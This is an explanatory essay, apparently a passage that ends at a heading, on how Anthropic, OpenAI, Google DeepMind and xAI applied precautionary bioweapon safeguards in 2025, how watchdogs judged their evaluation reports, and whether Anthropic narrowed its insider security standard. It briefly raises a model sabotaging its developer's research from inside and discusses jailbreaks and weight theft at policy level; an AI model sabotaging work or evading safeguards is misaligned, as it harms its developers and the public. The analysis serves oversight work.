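# Do precautionary AI safeguards show that safety frameworks work? The assessments of AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and The Midas Project

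## What did the companies announce in 2025, and who checked it?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which model abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards they would require. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. For about twenty months, the companies did not put the stricter safeguards into practice because they kept concluding that their new models were not capable enough to require them.

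Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each put stronger protections on a leading model because it might help people make biological weapons. Three of the four said they had not established that their model could do this. This was seemingly the first time the companies had used their safety frameworks at this level. Three outside watchdogs, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and The Midas Project, have examined parts of what happened.

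### How an if-then rule works

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. The rule that mattered in 2025 is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May.

The "if" condition is a capability threshold called CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The definition doesn't specify a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a model's test results mean it has reached the threshold.

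Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. That means either a fourfold rise in effective compute (performance expressed as the extra training computation that would have produced it) or six months of improvements in elicitation, the techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. If a model meets either condition, Anthropic must do a comprehensive assessment. It must map the ways an attacker could use the model, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw those skills out. It must also forecast how the results might change before the next round. The testers use versions without safety training, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

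Staff write all this up for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Those two formally determine whether the model has reached the threshold and share their conclusion with the board. Outside experts may comment.

The "then" is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has two parts. Under the Deployment Standard, the company must make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Under the Security Standard, it must protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, so the Deployment Standard is of little use if the weights are stolen. Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of insiders that the Security Standard covers, eight days before Anthropic released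 its first ASL-3 model. A company that cannot meet the standards immediately must find interim measures of equal strength or, if it can't, withdraw the model or delete its weights.

The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy matters most for the events of 2025. To rule out a threshold, Anthropic has to conclude from tests that a model is sufficiently far below it. If it cannot, the policy commits it to "act as though" the model had passed the threshold, even if it has not found the model dangerous. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

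### Four announcements

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not determined whether the model needed that standard but "could not rule out the need", and called the step "a precautionary measure". Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside specialists who tested it said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level.

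Anthropic applied the protections before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, because evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold and it was still running them at launch. Its announcement added that the RSP "allows us to err on the side of caution" by applying a higher standard than Anthropic is sure a model needs. The company also expected its first protections to have faults, and preferred to find and fix them before a model certainly required them. If later tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic might remove the protections.

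These reasons are not fully consistent. The word "allows" suggests that the safeguards were voluntary, but the company's own rule requires a developer to apply ASL-3 if it cannot rule out the threshold. Anthropic also says that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had found the protections necessary. It therefore seems to have made the decision before it had the final results on Claude Opus 4. The rule would have led to the same outcome, but the episode is weaker evidence than it looks that test results triggered the safeguards.

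OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs code to carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called "High" capability, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several gains that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold.

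The test results were mixed enough to make that worry reasonable. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. But it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio wrote to test searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts invited by OpenAI to try the system saw substantial potential for uplift, meaning that the model would help people do better at a dangerous task. They expected the largest gains among people with laboratory experience, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

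Google DeepMind's framework adds an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", meant to give early warning that a model is getting close. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the company reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for the level at which it could significantly help an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. It said more study was needed to determine whether the model had reached the critical level itself. It based this assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of fifteen experts, eight of them internal, who estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Outside testers found it more capable than before but still prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. Google DeepMind,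 too, described its approach as precautionary.

xAI's case is different. It released Grok 4 in July, and Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that the model had come out without a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August. Grok 4 had scored between 60 and 71 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on the version, against 22 per cent for human experts. xAI said it had deployed filters "due to" the model's strong biological capabilities, while judging the overall risk of malicious use to be low. The card does not date the filters, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Grok 4 had them at launch.

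xAI did not call this step precautionary in the card, and the word would not have fitted well. In a framework dated the same day, xAI (2025) made release depend on how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so xAI had no biological capability threshold to be unsure about. Only the other three companies made precautionary activations, in which a developer applies the stronger safeguards without having determined that its model reached the threshold.

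The protections varied considerably. Google DeepMind described its security using a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, with higher levels protecting the model's weights from more capable attackers. It is separate from Anthropic's ASLs.

| Model | Protection against misuse | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers in real time), later review of traffic, rewards for reported weaknesses | More than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers |
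| ChatGPT Agent | Trained refusals, a two-stage monitor on all traffic, account bans, rewards for reported weaknesses | Additional controls; no class of attacker named, on AI Lab Watch's reading |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Unspecified interventions in the model and the system around it, later review of traffic, account bans | SL2 |
| Grok 4 | Instructions to refuse, filters on narrow biological and chemical topics | Said to be sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor" |

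### The watchdogs

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the project, explained why the announcements mattered. A developer can show that a system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until May 2025, the companies argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Once a company concedes that its model might be dangerous, its case depends on its safeguards, so a weak filter or the theft of the model's weights matters much more.

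Stein-Perlman assesses individual models by comparing the conclusions in a company's release report with the tests behind them. In AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, for example, he went through OpenAI's results and then what its own framework required because of them. He had already argued that earlier reports did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. His site also graded companies, though in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, a month after the last of the four announcements.

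SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, scores the frameworks as written and has given none of them a high mark. Its ratings help show whether a company has committed to sound rules, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI applied those rules correctly to a particular model.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit directed by Tyler Johnston, records when companies change their policies or fail to do what they promised. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the sixteen, including xAI and Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group found risk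 thresholds vague across all the companies. Adoption has since spread somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then.

Stein-Perlman's was the only one of the three watchdog assessments to compare the four announcements, and it relied on public documents. The Midas tracker came out before any of the announcements, and SaferAI was grading something else. Some outsiders tested the models before release, such as the SecureBio staff who spent time with ChatGPT Agent, but they relied on a developer for access, and the public knows their findings largely through the developer's own report.

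### What "works" could mean

When Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026, it reviewed the old one and counted ASL-3 as a success. Anthropic said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers and the standard had proved feasible to implement. Both claims are plausible, and they matter because in 2023 nobody had shown that a developer could run a commercial model under such controls. But a framework can lead a company to build safeguards and still fail at other things its supporters expect of it.

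Whether safeguards are applied to the right models depends on the tests. When a company applies them as a precaution, as with Claude Opus 4, the only harm is to some legitimate users whom the filters block. If a company wrongly clears an earlier or smaller model, that model lacks safeguards it needs, and no announcement draws attention to the error.

People also expect the rules to hold when they are hard to follow. An if-then commitment is meant to bind a company when it would rather ship, but it does little if the company can weaken the required safeguards as its models approach the capability threshold. Anthropic said ASL-3 came "at reasonable costs", so 2025 was a fairly easy test of whether the rules would hold.

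Outsiders can check whether a developer protected the right model and kept to its rules under pressure only if two conditions are met. The threshold has to be definite enough for the company's determination to be wrong, and the company has to publish enough for someone else to notice the error. Otherwise outsiders have to take the company's word, even if it did protect the right model and keep to its rules.

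## Do the companies' reports support their conclusions?

AI companies usually release a major model with a system card or model card, a report that includes the results of their safety tests. Outsiders have little else to go on when they judge a determination. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that the reports fail at their main purpose because the companies published test results, many of them strong, and concluded that their models were safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion. The companies also rarely said what result would have changed their conclusion.

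The post came out on 9 June, less than three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. But its main criticism on biology was about models that the companies had cleared, which therefore didn't have the stronger safeguards.

### o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that the model did not reach the High threshold. But it also described its models as "on the cusp" of that threshold in biology. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell models apart. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Those results don't rule out dangerous ability, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought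 o3 lacked it.

Google DeepMind gave slightly more of a reason for clearing Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on that family of models, described experts questioning the model about different kinds of attack. They found some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable", but the model did not consistently help with every key step. The report's only scores came from six multiple-choice tests, and Google DeepMind compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

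Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the missing human scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts answered a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, the all-clear would be much more surprising to a reader who sees the human scores than to one who sees only the scores of other Gemini models.

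The human scores were part of a comparison, published in October 2025, of the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and two colleagues checked the reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. They gave the o3 report full or partial credit for 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude report earned credit for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report for at most 5 of 19. None of the three companies specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion or fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities.

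This is good support for Stein-Perlman's central complaint, from people who used a set procedure and invited the companies to dispute their marks. But STREAM came out after the three reports, so the companies couldn't have been following it. It also covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). It leaves out expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and trials with human participants, both of which Anthropic relied on heavily.

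### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 alongside the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it left under ASL-2, the standard it had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3. They judged Anthropic's reporting the most comprehensive among the eight companies they examined. The two Claude 4 models are therefore the best available case for seeing how a company got from test scores to a determination.

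Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives a threshold for most tests. In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent.

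| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant additional risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1 per cent | Above | Above |
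| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions from LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Nearing human level on three | Human level or better on three |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed threshold | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially higher risk in parts of the process |

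Claude Opus 4's result in the planning trial, 2.53 times the internet-only baseline, was within the "acceptable" range. Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that the company couldn't rule out ASL-3, which was sensible given the size of the groups. The internet-only score had a margin of 13 points either way. Varying that score alone within its margin would put Opus 4 anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 times the baseline, and Sonnet 4 anywhere from 1.1 to 3.5. If noise was a reason for caution about Opus 4, it was some reason for caution about Sonnet 4 too. Anthropic also acknowledged that the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model, though it didn't expect further testing to change the determination.

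The virology tasks are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Sonnet 4 scored above 0.50 on both, so neither result ruled out ASL-3. Under Anthropic's scheme, both results fell in a middle zone "requiring additional evaluation", as did Opus 4's result on the second task. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-*in* threshold, but that is much easier to show than that ASL-3 is ruled out. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the planning trial and the red-teaming were the additional evaluation, but it didn't present its argument that way.

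Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept observing that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe. This reasoning is right because Anthropic didn't know where Opus 4 stood relative to the capability threshold. Opus 4 might have been so far past it that Sonnet 4 was past it too.

Anthropic partly used a better comparison, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it said that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough" to require ASL-3. The two models were close on several tests. Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times the baseline in the planning trial and 18 out of 33 on the knowledge questions, and it did slightly better than Sonnet 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Deloitte's red-teamers also found the two similar. If Anthropic was right that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, it was probably right about Sonnet 4 too.

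But that leaves the same question about the previous model. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average in virology, and Anthropic had said when releasing it that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a threshold. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic didn't repeat that warning for the Claude 4 models. Relying on the previous model each time is also risky, because a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any one of them looking large. Anthropic gave this reason for not relying on one of its ASL-4 tests.

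Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd", those for the planning trial and the knowledge questions. He left his reasons to a companion website, but the problem seems to be that the thresholds are too high. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times a baseline of 25 per cent is 125 per cent. Unless the grading scale goes above 100, no model could have reached the level of "significant additional risk". Even with the limit at 2.8 times the baseline, a group of novices could score just under 70 per cent with the model's help and the risk would still count as acceptable.

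Anthropic reported that both models answered 17 of the 33 knowledge questions better than experts with doctorates in the relevant fields, and described this as "well below the threshold of concern". The capability threshold is about help for people with an undergraduate science degree, so it isn't obvious why a model should have to match or beat specialists on four-fifths of the questions before it causes concern. Anthropic did add that human grading made this test unreliable.

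### Did the tests show what the models could do?

Scores also depend on how well the company draws out the model's abilities. If the company withholds a useful tool, or the model stops early or formats its answer wrongly, the score understates what a determined user could get. Stein-Perlman thought the companies' reported results substantially understated their models' abilities, sometimes massively.

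His clearest example came from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of it when Anthropic ran the test, but had earlier scored 0.51 when METR did. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, so the difference between the two testers' results was about ten times the difference between the two models' scores. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, without explaining why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to count several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta had cleared a model on some hacking tests, and outside researchers with better methods raised its score on one set from 5 per cent to 100.

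Stein-Perlman described these examples as "cherry-picked", because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. None of them is about biology. Anthropic reported results over five attempts on its virology tasks and used model versions without safety training for much of its biology testing, so two common faults seem not to apply there. But it ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools.

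At least one testing choice in biology hid progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with a single correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues noted that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's choice isn't evidence of bad faith.

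### Do tests overstate the danger?

The best defence of the high thresholds came from Noosphere89, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, who argued that tests overstate how useful a model is in practice because they rarely require it to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes. On this view, a model may beat experts on short questions and still be of little use in a laboratory, so a company need not worry until scores are very high. Google DeepMind used the same reasoning for RE-Bench, setting its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to find short, self-contained tasks especially easy.

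The principle is plausible, but it doesn't tell a company how high to set the threshold, and it doesn't fit well with how Anthropic treated the two Claude models. Noosphere89 likewise argued that if the tests mean so little, Anthropic should have considered both models dangerous or neither.

Anthropic came closest to replying in September 2025. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) called the company's planning trial an imperfect proxy for a real attack but said the trial made it plausible that AI could help a non-expert attacker. It also described a small 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. This explains why Anthropic was cautious about Opus 4, but not why it was less cautious about Sonnet 4. In one respect it makes that difference harder to explain,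 because Anthropic counted both Claude 4 models' results in the planning trial as a warning sign.

The company said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers.

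Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that is not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

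The trial makes it more likely that the companies were right about the models they cleared. Its participants resembled the people described in Anthropic's capability threshold, and models that beat experts on written tests gave them modest help at most. The trial supports Noosphere89's view of the tests better than anything the companies published in 2025 does. But the companies didn't have these results when they made their determinations, so their conclusions could be correct and still have been poorly supported at the time.

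The study can't show whether Anthropic was right to separate its two models, because participants could switch between models freely. It also doesn't show that the precaution with Opus 4 was unnecessary. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished the core tasks that the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because the participants were new to using AI for this work and a persistent attacker might have better tools or more time. A company that must rule out significant help could not do so on this evidence alone.

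### Evidence for the safeguards

In a comment on the June post, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results would much affect companies' decisions about safeguards or release. If he is right, the quality of the safeguards matters more than that of the tests. In August 2025 he looked at how well the four companies had shown that people could not misuse their models through the companies' own services, where they keep control of the weights.

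AI Lab Watch found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and "decent evidence" that their safeguards were fairly robust, though not a complete argument that the models were safe. Anthropic had reported the results of automated tests and of human attempts to break its classifiers, along with its plans for responding to new weaknesses. Stein-Perlman remained unsure whether some companies kept their safeguards on all the time.

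Google DeepMind gave almost no information about its safeguards. It didn't say that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers, or how well they worked. xAI said that Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1 per cent when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims dubious because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately made its safeguards narrow, in which case they could still work for the topics they covered.

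OpenAI and Anthropic had thus made a better case that their safeguards worked than that their earlier models weren't dangerous, partly because safeguards are easier to test. A company can pay people to attack a filter and count how often they succeed, but nobody can carry out a biological attack to check whether a model's results on a biology test reflect the real danger.

### Have the 2026 reports improved?

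Anthropic's reports have changed in both form and conclusions. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk by considering its models' abilities and protections together, so its case no longer depended on showing that a model lacked an ability. Its later system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* (June 2026) noted that Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections in response to both. For known weapons, Anthropic has therefore moved from "cannot rule out" to concluding that these models meet the threshold.

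The difficult judgement is now about CB-2, and some of the old problems remain. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026), outside reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. They could also tell that this conclusion rested mostly on experts' findings that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. That is an improvement on Sonnet 4, for which Stein-Perlman could not identify the main basis for the conclusion. But the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

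The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one automated test, where they estimated that human participants had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had done so for some other risks. They considered such a check feasible because SecureBio had recently reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to unpublished material.

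## Did Anthropic lower its security standard in order to meet it?

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal Claude Opus 4's weights, including attempts by its own employees. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the model, Anthropic narrowed the range of employees it had to guard against.

### The change to the footnote

Anthropic made the change in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and explained it in the changelog at the end. The standard now excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable insiders a government might recruit or coerce. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

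Whether the change was minor depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic defines the term by access rather than skill, so it covers anyone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

| Type of insider | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it | Covered | Not covered |
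| State-compromised, but not highly sophisticated | Covered | Not covered |
| State-compromised and highly sophisticated | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic gave a separate justification for each of the two abilities that trigger ASL-3 security. On weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It thought the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The other ability is doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. There, Anthropic mainly feared that the model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

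The argument about weapons is incomplete because it is based on how many people might steal the weights, and a single thief who published them would give everyone the model without its safeguards. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic explained that stolen weights would allow the long, unsupervised exchanges it was most concerned about.

### The criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the fullest case against the change the day after the release. He doesn't belong to any of the three watchdogs. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could access them. Greenblatt guessed that the group with access included anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff.

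He also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders. Anthropic still had to keep out organized cybercriminals, but hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account or computer. If a company isn't secure against an employee with access, it may not be secure against a criminal who has hacked that employee. Greenblatt added that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the standard no longer covers them, they have a harder time noticing that the company has fallen short and complaining about it.

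He had some sympathy for Anthropic's argument about weapons but rejected the one about AI research. A model that could replace a junior researcher might speed up AI development considerably, so a hostile or careless group would gain a lot by stealing it. ASL-3 security would also have to be enough until a model reached the next threshold, which he thought might mean AI research running at about five times its normal speed. He did not think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a very serious danger in itself. He was more concerned that outsiders could not tell what had happened.

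The watchdogs made the same charge more briefly. Stein-Perlman called the exclusion "dubious" in AI Lab Watch's August comparison of the four companies, and wrote that Anthropic had added it "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard". In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, a July article for The Midas Project, Kelly (2025) argued that last-minute changes had weakened the policy and damaged its credibility. Kelly contrasted this with how Anthropic's founders talk about the policy. One of them, Tom Brown, had likened it to a "holy document".

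### Was Anthropic already breaking its own rule?

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before 14 May. He asked why the company would change the standard if its security had already met the old one when it found that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Testing his suspicion requires knowing when Anthropic had to start applying ASL-3.

Under the policy, the duty began once Anthropic determined that it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's 22 May announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, applied the duty more broadly, to models that the company had "not yet determined" to be far enough below the threshold. The policy also covers storing a model, so the duty could begin before release. Therefore, if the old security standard was in force when the duty began, calling the step precautionary doesn't excuse Anthropic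 from meeting that standard.

But Anthropic did not say in its report on the activation when it concluded that it couldn't rule out the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, it had to meet the old standard for at least a few days or use equally strong interim measures. If it reached it later, the old standard never applied to Claude Opus 4, at least by the policy's wording.

Greenblatt listed several ways in which Anthropic might have complied:

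- It had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep. It could, for example, have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed.
- A late security assessment found a weakness, and Anthropic used temporary measures until it had amended the policy.
- It reached its conclusion about the model only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that Anthropic decided at most eight days before release. Delaying the tests until the rule had changed would be worse.

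Temporary measures are quite plausible. The policy gave the example of moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy changes. They would not have had to announce the measures, so the public might never have known.

Anthropic may simply have meant what it wrote. It had to study likely attackers to apply ASL-3, and it may have concluded that guarding against these insiders wasn't worth the effort. Stein-Perlman's explanation could also be true, since a company can find a protection both unnecessary and hard to provide. Anthropic had revised the policy on 31 March without changing the rule on insiders, so something probably made the rule more pressing in the following six weeks.

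The security Anthropic described at launch fits either account. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. So the excluded insiders did face controls. But Anthropic also said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", which suggests those protections were incomplete.

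Public evidence does not establish why Anthropic made the change. Given the timing, the old standard was probably difficult or expensive to meet, and a rule is not much of a constraint if a company can relax it for that reason just before it applies. Showing that Anthropic committed a breach would also require knowing when it reached its conclusion about the model and what security it had on that day.

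### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

The new footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably violating even the amended standard. The standard covers attacks by "corporate espionage teams", and Anthropic runs Claude in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka wrote that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

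Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later told Habryka that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who has written about the policy's design, also said that the amendment put this threat out of scope. These statements can all be true if Anthropic applied the same standard everywhere and that standard did not cover a cloud provider's executives.

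That is true only if the executives count as insiders. Habryka thought this stretched the word too far, because nearly everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas other readers had expected 50 to 100 to be excluded. Karnofsky found his reading natural and pointed to a US government definition of insider threats. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights.

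Karnofsky then conceded that he had been taking "sophisticated insider" to mean a person with authorized access to the weights, whereas the footnote refers to access to systems that process them. Even after asking around, he was "not sure" why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

Neither reading solves all of Anthropic's problems. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, the amendment excluded fewer of the company's own employees, which answers part of Greenblatt's criticism. But Anthropic must then prevent theft by data-center staff who can reach the machines without being authorized to see the weights. Karnofsky guessed that they would find theft difficult, though he wasn't confident. As worded, the amendment lets Anthropic exclude those people, if they count as insiders at all, but it also excludes more of the company's own staff.

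The practical danger may be small. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider an attempted theft worth the risk within a year, and he did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. Karnofsky was mainly concerned about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and he thought the cloud scenario added little to that risk. He said he would push for clearer or revised wording in the next version. Still, six months after the amendment, people who had studied it closely couldn't agree on whom it excluded. The scope of ASL-3 security continued to matter because Anthropic's 2026 rewrite kept at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, as GovAI explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

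### The promise to define ASL-4

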